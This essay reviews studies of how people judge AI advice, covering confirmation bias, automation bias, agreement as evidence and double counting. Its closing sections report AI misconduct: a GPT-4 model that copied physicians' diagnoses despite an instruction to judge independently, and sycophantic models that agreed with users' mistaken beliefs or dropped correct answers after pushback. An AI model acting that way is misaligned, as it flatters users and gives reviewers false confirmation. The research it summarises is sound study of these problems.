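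All three samples were small, especially for conclusions about subgroups. The result on commitment depends on comparing the men who committed with the men who did not, out of 117 participants in total. With so few people in each group, a handful of unusual answers can create or hide a difference. Ebersole found a similar result on another task, where committing to an evaluation of scientific studies before seeing their results removed the link between people's beliefs and their ratings. But the details of a method seem to matter. *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 ways of reducing bias. The best ones mostly directed attention to relevant criteria, but some very similar ones had different effects.

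### What happened when researchers tried again

Tierney and colleagues returned to the police chief experiment with a larger sample. Uhlmann was on the team, so the new study was not fully independent of the old one. The team combined materials from the first of the 2005 experiments with some from a 2007 experiment by the same two researchers, and registered its predictions in advance. It did not repeat the experiment on commitment.

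The original effects did not replicate. Overall, an applicant's gender had no effect on how important participants considered the criteria. Male evaluators now slightly preferred the woman, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. Of the 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 predicted that male evaluators would favor the man.

Participants who considered themselves highly objective did adjust the criteria, giving more importance to the qualities that the female applicant had. In 2005, people with the same view of themselves had adjusted the criteria in favor of the man.

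Tierney and colleagues consider several reasons for the reversal. Attitudes toward women at work had changed in the more than 15 years since the original experiments. Participants who strongly rejected sexist beliefs tended to favor the woman, and so did those who had taken part in similar studies before and may have guessed what this one was about. The team finds somewhat more support for the explanation that participants guessed the purpose, because only men showed the preference, and men are more likely to worry about appearing sexist. The team also gave some participants a blow to their self-image and others a boost. Men in the first group rated the female applicant less favorably than men in the second, though they still did not prefer the male applicant. This fits the original idea that motives affect such judgments, but it reproduces little of the original findings.

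The claim that evaluators bend the criteria for police chief toward men has therefore not held up. The broader claim that people bend criteria toward whichever candidate they favor has some support from the participants who felt objective. This support is limited, because the shift did not appear in the sample as a whole and a study that tests many relationships will usually find some by chance.

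Nobody repeated the experiment on commitment in the re-examination, so its result was neither supported nor contradicted there. But the experiment relied on men preferring the male applicant, and that preference did not appear in the newer study. If researchers repeated the experiment today in the same form, there might be no bias for the commitment to remove.

The job-offer experiments are better evidence that the weights shift, because they measured the weights before and after and do not depend on attitudes toward men and women. However, all the participants were students at one university choosing between imaginary jobs, and the result for weights was clear in one experiment but patchy in the other.

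None of these studies involved advice from an AI, so we can only infer that reviewers treat a recommendation the way these participants treated applicants and job offers. The inference is reasonable because the steps require only a leaning, an option with mixed qualities, and freedom to decide what matters, and a reviewer of AI advice often has all three. Her situation differs from the students' in ways that could matter. She may have to defend her decision to colleagues, who might notice that reliability became crucial only this year. But she can also often choose among many performance measures, which gives her more ways to support her leaning than a four-line job offer does.

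### Why the verdict feels objective

A director who has gone through these steps can review her reasoning and find nothing wrong with it. She now sincerely thinks reliability matters more than cost, and Birch fails by that standard. Without a written standard, she has nothing to remind her that she used to weigh them differently.

The students in the first job-offer experiment were similarly confident in their choice. Each offer had two advantages and two drawbacks, and the location had swayed most students, yet their confidence averaged above 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whichever job they took. Simon and colleagues attribute this high confidence to the same process, since little remains in favor of the other job once the ratings have shifted.

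Uhlmann and Cohen went further and proposed that feeling objective can make people more biased. Someone who trusts her own objectivity may treat a thought as true because she had it, and act on it without checking it. In their 2007 research, people prompted to think of themselves as objective relied more on their sexist beliefs. The re-examination also used a prompt of this kind, but it made men rate the female applicant more favorably, so the direction of the effect is not settled. Feeling objective may strengthen whatever leaning a person already has, which would fit both results, but neither study was designed to test that.

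In both the original experiment and the later one, the participants who felt most objective were the ones who adjusted the criteria. A reviewer's sincere assurance that she judged the AI's recommendation on its merits is therefore poor evidence that she did. An organization would learn more by asking her how much weight she gave each criterion and comparing those weights with the ones she used for the last recommendation she liked.

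## Do people accept AI advice because it agrees with them?

In studies of advice that people believe comes from an AI, they tend to trust it more when it fits their own view, and agreement can make them surer that they were right. But many also give up their own answer when the AI contradicts it. In a 2026 study of ear diagnoses, clinicians who had disagreed with the AI switched to its answer about four times out of five when they looked again.

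In the supplier example, a director who ignores the AI and always buys from Alder makes the same purchases as one with confirmation bias. So people may accept advice more often when it agrees with them even if the agreement did not affect how they judged it.

It therefore helps to separate acceptance from trust and confidence. Trust is how reliable the reviewer thinks the advice is, and confidence is how sure she is of her own decision. When the AI recommends Alder, the director's purchase stays the same, but she may trust the AI more and stop wondering whether Alder is too expensive. Her trust can affect which advice she follows next year, and her confidence can affect whether she asks a third foundry for a bid.

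### Trusting advice that fits

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested a mock AI on 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three crime reports, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects, one of which the AI recommended. The researchers had interviewed police officers to find out which place fitted officers' professional intuition. In the robbery it was the one near the highway, because people who rob cash machines usually escape in fast cars. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the place that fitted officers' intuition and whether it gave a reason.

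The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages from 294 completed scenarios.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends the place that fits officers' intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| AI recommends the other place | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Agreement with officers' intuition raised their trust in a recommendation by about 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations had no statistically significant effect. Average trust stayed above the midpoint of the scale even when the recommendation went against officers' intuition, so on average they did not distrust it.

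The evidence that officers were also more likely to follow advice that agreed with them is weaker. Officers were more likely to follow recommendations they trusted more, but each extra point of trust multiplied the odds by only about 1.3. An extra 0.38 points would raise the odds by about 10%, which would turn a 70% chance of following the AI into about 72%. Agreement could also affect behavior in ways other than through trust, but the main analysis did not directly compare how often officers followed advice that agreed with them and advice that didn't.

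The researchers also did not ask officers for their own choice before showing them the recommendation. Some officers probably preferred the place that the interviews had marked as counterintuitive, so the advice classed as disagreeing with them actually matched their own choice. Such mistakes would make the measured effect on trust smaller than the real one. Another group of officers received no recommendation, but Selten and colleagues left it out of their analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

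Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) did record a first answer. In their experiment, as summarized in *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), mental health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis from a written case and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their diagnosis. The difference in trust is more informative than the difference in acceptance, because people who ignored the AI completely would also have "accepted" more of the matching recommendations.

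### Following advice that fits a stereotype

A prior judgment can also be a belief about a group of people. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) looked for what they call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants acted as members of a school board and chose which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The two conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. Half the participants believed that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half believed that consultants had.

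The first experiment, with 605 members of the public, tested only automation bias. In both groups, about 12% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, and roughly four in five dismissed the one with the worst written evaluation, even though the researchers had told them the scores were 95% accurate.

In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one for others. The table shows how many participants of Dutch descent followed the score and dismissed her.

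| | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Public, score from an algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, score from consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Public, both groups together | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, score from an algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, score from consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants, both groups together | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Only the second experiment, with the public, found selective adherence. The overall result was borderline, with a p-value of 0.042 on a one-sided test and 0.083 on a two-sided one. The effect also came almost entirely from participants who thought the scores came from consultants. Among those who thought the scores came from an algorithm, the surname made a difference of one percentage point. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that the gap between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the effect may be the same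 for both kinds of advice, but the experiment is still weak evidence about AI in particular.

In the third experiment, civil servants were less likely to follow the score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. They took the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authorities used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants alert to discrimination. Participants may also have wanted to look unprejudiced to a survey panel with government links. The result suggests that people can resist a stereotype when they are aware of it, or at least give answers that hide it.

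None of these experiments measured participants' own views of Moroccan-Dutch teachers, so the stereotype is a rougher stand-in for prior judgment than a recorded first answer would be. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also describe a 2018 study by Stevenson of real decisions in Kentucky court records. Judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black defendant. This fits selective adherence, but judges also see details in case files that may be missing from the records researchers use.

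### Changing a diagnosis to match the AI

Medical studies more often report the opposite problem. Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice, whatever its source. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked three professors who specialized in the ear and ten doctors still training in the field to diagnose 100 images of eardrums. For the main diagnosis, they chose between a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. Three months later they saw the same images in a new order, with the AI's diagnosis.

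Clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of the 1,300 readings. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these (79%), and 379 of those switches were correct. Switching usually helped because the AI was right on 95 of the 100 images, while the professors working alone had been right 79% of the time and the most junior doctors 54%.

When the AI was right and the clinician had been wrong, the clinician switched to the AI's answer roughly 85% of the time. The published counts imply that in 41 to 46 of the disagreements the clinician had been right and the AI wrong. The clinician's second answer was wrong in 13 of these, or about 30%. The clinicians were therefore not simply copying the AI, since they followed good advice much more often than they gave up a correct answer. However, all of the AI's mistakes came from five images.

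Clinicians changed 46 diagnoses from right to wrong. In 33 of these cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's correct first answer, so wrong AI advice did not cause the change. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 changes to ordinary variation in how one person reads the same image twice. They are about 4% of the readings in which the AI and the clinician's first answer were both right.

The same variation affects the 395 apparent acceptances. The 499 disagreements must include many hard images, which a doctor may well read differently the second time without any help. Yi and colleagues had no group that read the images twice without the AI, so they cannot tell how many of the 395 changes would have happened anyway. The doctors had also given their first answers three months earlier, and many had probably forgotten them and so would not have noticed that they were overruling themselves.

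### Growing more confident after agreement

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues recorded each participant's first answer moments before giving the advice. The 81 participants, who were mostly young and had no medical role in the study, each read eight descriptions of a patient's symptoms. After each description, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A voice they believed was an AI then recommended a diagnosis and gave a short reason based on the symptoms. Participants then chose and rated again. The researchers had scripted the advice to confirm four of each person's answers and contradict the other four.

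| | AI confirms | AI contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average confidence before | 4.46 | 4.42 |
| Average confidence after | 5.42 | 4.34 |
| Average time to decide again | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Participants gave up their own diagnosis almost half the time when the AI contradicted it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like automation bias. Their case for confirmation bias depends mainly on participants' confidence, which rose by almost one point after agreement but hardly fell after contradiction.

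That comparison is less clear than it seems, because people who changed their diagnosis then rated their confidence in a different one. In the 176 trials where participants kept their diagnosis despite the contradiction, their confidence in it fell by 0.36 points. In the 148 trials where they switched, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than in the old one. Averaging the two groups gives a figure close to zero, although contradiction clearly affected both.

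Even among people who kept their diagnosis, confidence fell less after contradiction than it rose after agreement. But contradiction had affected these people least, since the others had switched. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agreement makes people more confident than that they discount contradiction. Earlier studies that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues review also found that agreement from another person raised confidence more than disagreement lowered it.

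Participants took more than twice as long to decide when the advice contradicted them, as we would expect if people scrutinize advice more closely when they disagree with it. But the difference was only three seconds, which leaves little time for scrutiny, and it could also arise because participants had to reconsider their choice after being told it was wrong.

A rise in confidence is harmless if the diagnosis is correct. Nobody scored the answers in this experiment, so the results do not show how often the AI made people surer of a mistake. But this can happen to specialists. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumor. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's mistaken estimate, it reinforced the mistake, which the researchers call false confirmation. An organization that counts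 only how often reviewers change their minds would miss this, because the pathologist's answer stays the same.

### Changing a belief without changing the decision

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) measured beliefs more finely. They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100%, that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's judgment of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answer. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning a $6 bonus.

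When the AI agreed with participants who were at least 90% sure that someone was over 21, their estimates changed by less than one percentage point on average. Participants who were very sure changed their estimates much more when the AI contradicted them. Among those who had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI said "over". Among those who had put it at 90% or more, the average fell from 97.6% to 77.6% when the AI said "under". Participants who leaned only slightly against the AI's answer changed their estimates by about 8 points.

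These participants do not seem to have been protecting their beliefs. If those who started at 2.5% had been right to be so certain, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, would have moved them only to about 7%, given how often this AI was right. They moved further, and were probably right to, because participants' first guesses fell on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time, while the AI was right 76% of the time.

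On average, very confident people still stayed on the side where they had started. Someone who goes from 97.6% to 77.6% would still let the person into a bar, while someone who goes only from 45% to 53% would now make the opposite decision. So the AI can change strong beliefs the most and still change decisions mostly among people who were nearly undecided. If the pump company recorded only whether its director bought from Birch, it could not tell whether the AI had nearly persuaded her or had left her as sure of Alder as before.

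Participants would also have done better by giving the AI more weight. Their final answers were on the correct side 66% of the time, still ten percentage points below the AI. Telling half of the participants how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they revised their answers.

Agreement from the AI raised people's confidence in the self-diagnosis experiment but had almost no effect in the face experiment. Part of the explanation is that people who are already 95% sure have little room to become surer. But even participants who were only about 62% sure that someone was over 21 did not change their confidence on average when the AI agreed. One possible reason is that the medical AI explained its answer, which gave people something new to believe, while the AI in the face experiment gave only a label. Another is that participants in the face experiment had 160 photographs to get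 through and may have left the slider alone when they saw no reason to move it.

### Attitudes toward AI

A reviewer can have an opinion about AI without having one about the question the AI is answering. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures and planted errors in some of them. Presumably few workers had any idea beforehand how much a given company emitted.

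A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had filled in a short survey of their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who were more skeptical caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues describe attitude as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of age, sex and ethnicity. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for those characteristics and time spent on the task, but it is still a correlation, because attitudes to AI can't be randomly assigned.

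The experiment also varied three things at random. Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they called one wrong, and this half rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference. Workers were also no more suspicious of later figures when the first three were all wrong than when they were all correct, which is surprising and may mean that they judged each table separately.

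If this is also true in a purchasing office, two managers with no preference between Alder and Birch could still treat the same recommendation differently, because one likes AI and the other does not. Asking them beforehand which foundry they favored would not reveal that difference.

### Why the results differ

Expertise explains some of the differences. In the ear study, the professors switched to the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements, compared with 80% for the junior trainees and 84% for the senior ones. This fits the expectation in the medical guidance mentioned earlier that experts would be more skeptical. Their skepticism hurt their accuracy, because they were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected the AI's answer. With the AI's help, they were correct 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the senior trainees and 95% for the AI alone. However, the study included only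 three professors. The researchers also excluded all images that the two specialists had labeled differently, which probably made the AI look better than it would in a clinic.

Expertise cannot be the whole explanation, since trainee ear doctors deferred to the AI much more often than the laypeople in the self-diagnosis experiment. The time between the first answer and the advice may also matter. After the AI contradicted them, 54% of the laypeople who had just stated a diagnosis kept it. The ear clinicians, who had given their diagnoses three months earlier, repeated them in only 18% of disagreements. People may be more likely to defend an answer they have just given, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that this is only a guess.

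Some answers are also easier to check than others. A doctor who reads "perforated eardrum" can go back to the image and look for the hole. A police officer cannot look up where the suspects will go, so he has little but his own experience to judge the advice by. If reviewers rely on agreement mainly when they have no better test, the effect should be larger in jobs like the officer's. The same would apply to many business decisions, where the result may not be known for a year.

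The effect of high stakes is largely untested. The ear clinicians took a median of three seconds per image with no patient waiting for the result, and the police officers were not chasing a real suspect. A manager who could lose her job over a bad contract might check the AI's advice more carefully, or she might stick with her own judgment because she would find it easier to defend.

Experts may also want something other than agreement from an AI. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians reason about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which the best treatment is often uncertain. They observed and interviewed six intensive care teams, and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while working through complex cases with several kinds of AI information. The clinicians valued information that was compatible with their current goals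 and added to what they already knew. Advice that only repeats a doctor's own plan is compatible with it but adds little. The AI information also led physicians to consider alternatives and resolve contradictions in a case. The results do not show how often physicians accept AI advice.

### Which reviewers had a standard

| Study | Reviewers | First answer recorded? | What reviewers had to judge by | Main outcome |
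|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues | 124 police officers | No | Their own experience | Trust |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | 2,854 members of the public and civil servants | No | A conflicting written evaluation, with no rule for weighing it | Acceptance |
| Yi and colleagues | 13 clinicians | Yes, three months before | Fixed diagnostic categories and their own training | Accuracy and match with the AI |
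| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | 81 laypeople | Yes, just before | A description of symptoms | Acceptance, confidence and time |
| Kovach and colleagues | 377 laypeople | Yes, just before | A photograph | Change in belief |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | No | Written rules on every screen | Errors caught |

Only Beck and colleagues gave reviewers something close to a pre-defined standard. Their rules required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be in tonnes. A task with one correct figure needs no weights or pass mark, so these rules served most of the purpose that a full standard would serve in the supplier case. In the ear and face studies, the researchers could score people against a correct answer, but they did not give reviewers criteria for judging the AI's answer. The remaining studies had neither a correct answer nor such criteria.

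Workers' attitudes toward AI made a difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment even though the rules were on the screen. One reason may be that workers did not always apply the rules correctly. They caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had garbled a number and about 77% of those in which it had used a number from the wrong row or year. They caught 31% of the errors they could recognize only by understanding the rules.

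## When is agreement good evidence that the AI is right?

The Dutch police officers who trusted an AI more when its advice matched their professional intuition may have been reasoning well. If two judges who are usually right reach the same answer separately, that answer is more likely to be correct than if only one of them had given it. A director who has dealt with foundries for six years knows a good deal about them, so her agreement with the AI is evidence that it is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how good her judgment is and whether she and the AI reached their answers separately.

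### What agreement is worth

Take a question with two possible answers, such as which of two foundries will serve the pump company better. Let a be the share of such questions that the AI gets right, and h the share that the reviewer gets right. Assume that they make independent errors, which means that their mistakes coincide no more often than chance would make them. Then both are right with probability ah, and both are wrong with probability (1 − a)(1 − h). When there are only two answers, two judges who are both wrong must have given the same wrong answer, so these two cases cover every agreement. Given that they agree, the chance that the AI is right is

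ah / (ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)).

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the director 70%. Over 100 decisions, we would expect this:

| | Director right | Director wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 56 | 24 |
| AI wrong | 14 | 6 |

They agree in 62 decisions, and the AI is right in 56 of those, or 90%. They disagree in 38, and the AI is right in 24 of those, or 63%.

If the director were only guessing, and so were right half the time, her agreement would leave the AI's chance of being right at 80%. If she were right only 40% of the time, her agreement would lower it to 73%. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers, because two judges who are both wrong may pick different wrong answers. If there were a third foundry and the two wrong choices were equally tempting, agreement would raise the AI's chance of being right to 95% instead of 90%.

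Agreement can also be a reason to trust the AI more in future. Suppose the company has just bought its AI and thinks it equally likely that the AI is right 90% of the time or only 50%. The director would agree with the 90% version 66% of the time and with the 50% version half the time. After one agreement, the chance that the company has the 90% version rises from 50% to 57%, and after one disagreement it falls to 40%. A long run of agreements or disagreements would change the estimate much more than a single case does.

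### Using agreement as a filter

If the director accepts only the recommendations that match her own choice, she is right in 56 of the 62 decisions where she and the AI agree. In the other 38 she keeps her own choice and is right in 14. That makes 70 out of 100, the same as without the AI. If she followed the AI every time, she would be right in 80. The extra ten come from the 38 disagreements, where the AI is right in 24 and she is right in 14.

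She does gain confidence, and some of it is justified. When the AI agrees with her, she should become 90% sure of her choice, and when it disagrees she should drop to 37%. Over the 100 decisions, her confidence would then average 70%, which matches how often she is right. If she raises her confidence when the AI agrees but stays at 70% when it disagrees, her confidence averages 83% while her accuracy is still 70%. The laypeople in the self-diagnosis experiment who kept their answers showed a milder version of this overconfidence.

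A reviewer has two good reasons to keep her own answer when the AI disagrees. The first is that she is more accurate than the AI. If she were right 90% of the time, the AI would be right in only 31% of their disagreements. The second is that one mistake would do more harm than the other. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) gives a rule from decision theory. A reviewer should accept a claim only if its probability is higher than the harm of wrongly accepting it divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. If wrongly moving to Birch would do the pump company four times as much harm as wrongly staying with Alder, the threshold is 80%. A 63% chance that Birch is better falls short, so the director should stay with Alder even though Birch is probably the better foundry.

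As MacCoun points out, if one error would do more harm than another, that can justify a different verdict but not a different reading of how strong the evidence is. The director may refuse the recommendation because switching is risky, but that risk doesn't justify recording the AI's analysis as poor.

A company that scores the AI by how often it agrees with the director will get a misleading result. The AI in the example is right 80% of the time but would score 62%. A perfect AI would score 70%, because it would disagree with the director every time she was wrong. An AI that repeated her opinion would score 100%, although it would be right only 70% of the time.

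Agreement has some value as a score, because a more accurate AI will agree with the reviewer more often if she does better than chance and the AIs' errors are independent of hers. But with this director, ten extra points of accuracy add only four points of agreement, so the company would need a long record to tell a good AI from a mediocre one. Ada, the AI used by General Atlantic's investing committee, agrees with the committee 80 to 90% of the time. If the two were equally accurate, made independent errors and faced yes-or-no questions, agreement of 85% would mean that each was right about 92% of the time. That accuracy is plausible if most proposals are easy to judge, but if most are hard, Ada and the committee more likely share some of their mistakes.

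### Is it a bias to judge evidence by what one already believes?

Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after new evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence, so a prior judgment is a legitimate part of the calculation. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* applies this to medicine. If two treatments produce the same positive result in essentially identical studies, it may still be right to accept that one works and treat the other as unproven, because the first was more plausible to begin with.

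It is harder to say whether a belief should also affect how someone rates the evidence itself. *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) examined this in two studies that MacCoun describes. In the first, Koehler gave people weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues and then showed them research of low or high quality. They rated research more favorably when it fitted their new beliefs, especially if those beliefs were strong. In the second, professionals on both sides of the debate about extrasensory perception showed the same effect, skeptics more strongly than parapsychologists.

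*What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) argues that people who learn about evidence from someone else's report can reasonably use their prior beliefs to judge the source. A thermometer that reads 35°C in a snowstorm is probably broken, and the reading may be the only sign of the fault. A surprising report is likewise a reason to doubt whoever made it, so two people with opposite beliefs can rate the same source differently without either being irrational. On this argument, the simple Bayesian view is too strict for such cases, because it requires people to judge a study's quality separately from their doubts about its conclusion and combine the two afterwards. The students who rated studies of the death penalty went wrong by that standard, but they were reading summaries of research they could not inspect, and a director reading an AI's recommendation is in the same position.

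Hahn and Harris also argue that psychologists use the word "bias" too readily. In their view, researchers must show that a way of reasoning departs systematically from the truth, not just that it sometimes fails or that two groups respond differently. They describe a simulation by Olsson (2013) in which artificial agents learned both from the world and from one another, and adjusted their trust in each other based on what they were told. Most agents arrived at the truth, but a minority came to believe something false and distrust everyone who disagreed. This result supports adjusting trust in this way as a policy for a large population, but a company with one purchasing director can't know whether she belongs to the majority.

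Some of the evidence is difficult to explain as reasonable caution about surprising sources. MacCoun reports that in Ditto and Lopez's saliva test, students who received the bad result were more than twice as likely to retest themselves. Surprise might justify the retesting, but it doesn't justify rating the disease as less serious than the other students did, which they also did. MacCoun also describes an experiment in which Mahoney (1977) sent specialists in behavior modification a research paper in versions with identical methods but different results. Reviewers were more likely to notice an accidental but relevant typographical mistake when the results went against their own approach. Perhaps they were right to read an unwelcome paper more closely, but reviewers who received welcome results more often missed a real mistake.

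### Counting an opinion twice

*First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) uses the example of a teacher to show where reasonable updating ends. When a student gives an unclear exam answer, the teacher may reasonably interpret it in light of what she knows about the student, and so give a good student more credit than a weak one for much the same words. But she would be wrong to treat the difference in grades later as new evidence that one student is better, because that difference came from her own opinion.

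The purchasing director can make this mistake with the figures above. Her own judgment gives Alder odds of 7 to 3, and an AI recommendation for Alder multiplies those odds by 4, to 28 to 3, or 90%. That figure already includes her opinion. If she then becomes more confident because she agrees with the AI, she multiplies by 7 to 3 a second time and gets 96%.

Double counting does more damage when she and the AI disagree. If the AI recommends Birch, the odds are 12 to 7 in Birch's favor, or 63%. That figure already takes her preference for Alder into account. If she uses it as a measure of how far to trust the AI and then weighs it against her preference again, Birch's chance falls to 42% and she wrongly favors Alder.

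The second count may come much later, when someone judges the AI using the director's files, where some of the recorded mistakes are only her disagreements with it.

Rabin and Schrag built a mathematical model of what happens when such mistakes accumulate. A person starts neutral between two hypotheses and receives a series of signals, each of which points to the true one with the same probability. Once she leans one way, she misreads a certain share of the contrary signals as support. She does not know she does this, and she otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

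Suppose each delivery report points to the better foundry 75% of the time, and the director misreads half of the reports that contradict her view as supporting it. If she wrongly favors Alder, 25% of the reports support Alder, and she misreads half of the other 75%. In total, 62.5% seem to her to support Alder, so further reports will tend to strengthen her mistake. In the model, she has a 13% chance of becoming certain of the wrong foundry, however many reports she reads. If she misread a third of the contrary reports or fewer, she would eventually reach the right answer.

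With the same rate of misreading, the chance of ending up certain of the wrong foundry falls from 34% when each report is right 60% of the time to 2% when each is right 90% of the time. Judgments with weak feedback are therefore the most exposed to this error.

Even so, a biased person's best guess in the model is right more often than not, although on average she is too sure of it. Someone who has only recently changed her mind is a likely exception to this overconfidence. If the director preferred Alder for years and has just come to favor Birch, she probably misread some of the evidence for Birch, so the case for Birch may be stronger than she thinks. Rabin and Schrag chose their rates of misreading to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured the rate among people who review AI advice. The rate probably varies from person to person. *Contested science* reports that people with more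 insight into how they interpret evidence are less likely to polarize.

### When the AI has seen the reviewer's answer

The analysis so far assumes that the director and the AI make independent errors. This assumption fails if the director writes "we've always been happy with Alder" in her request and the AI favors Alder as a result. Suppose the AI repeats her opinion in some share of cases, and in the rest it judges independently and is right 80% of the time.

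| Share of cases in which the AI echoes her | How often they agree | AI right when they agree | AI right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 90% | 80% |
| A quarter | 72% | 83% | 78% |
| Half | 81% | 78% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 70% |

If the AI echoes her half the time, it is right in 78% of the cases where they agree, instead of 90%. The AI has become less accurate overall, but a company that scores it by agreement would see its score rise from 62% to 81%.

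Disagreement remains just as informative in this example. An AI that echoes her never contradicts her, so every contradiction comes from an independent judgment, and the AI is still right in 63% of them. Eidels (2023) similarly asks, in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, whether a result should carry more weight when it supports a theory that the researchers reporting it did not believe.

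A randomized trial with doctors suggests that echoing can be common. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US physicians diagnosed up to six difficult cases based on real patients, with help from a customized version of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. One group of 27 could consult the AI from the start. The other 43 first wrote down their own answers using ordinary references, then pasted these into the AI with the case and revised them after reading its response. The AI had instructions to analyze each case independently before considering what the physician had written.

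Specialists scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who or what had produced them.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references only | 75% |
| Physicians who consulted the AI second | 82% |
| Physicians who consulted the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The score for physicians without AI comes from the first answers of the group that consulted the AI second. Physicians scored clearly higher with the AI than without it, whether they consulted it first or second. The three-point difference between the two groups could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), as could the AI's lead over the physicians who used it. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who consulted it second (1.1 to 16).

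While reading the transcripts, the researchers noticed signs that the AI was not following the instruction to work independently. They randomly sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group and matched by patient, and checked how often the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. It did so in 48% of cases when the AI had access to the physician's answers and 3% when it did not. Recommended next steps overlapped completely in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively.

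The sample is small, and the researchers had not planned the analysis. But the gap between 14 of 29 cases (48%) and 1 of 29 (3%) is very large, and both groups had the same patients. As a rough estimate, an AI that copied the physician's list in 46% of cases, and matched it 3% of the time in the rest, would produce the 48%. That 46% is close to the half in the example, although a list of diagnoses is not a two-option question.

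The AI still helped the physicians who had shown it their answers. Their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. So an AI's advice can be useful even when its agreement is weak evidence. The physicians may not have made that distinction, since 97% of those who consulted the AI second agreed that its recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Some of that confidence presumably came from seeing their own diagnoses repeated.

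### AI that tells users what they seem to believe

Researchers call an AI's tendency to tell users what they appear to believe or want sycophancy. One likely cause is that developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate answers higher when they agree with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarizes several measurements from 2025. Wang and colleagues found that when users stated a mistaken belief in plain terms, such as "I believe the answer is X", models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Fanous and colleagues found that on medical and mathematical questions, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. These figures may not hold for the newest models.

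Rathje and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use such an AI again, even though brief conversations with it had made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic models as less biased. A company that chooses between AI systems by asking its managers which one they prefer could therefore end up with the one that agrees with them most.

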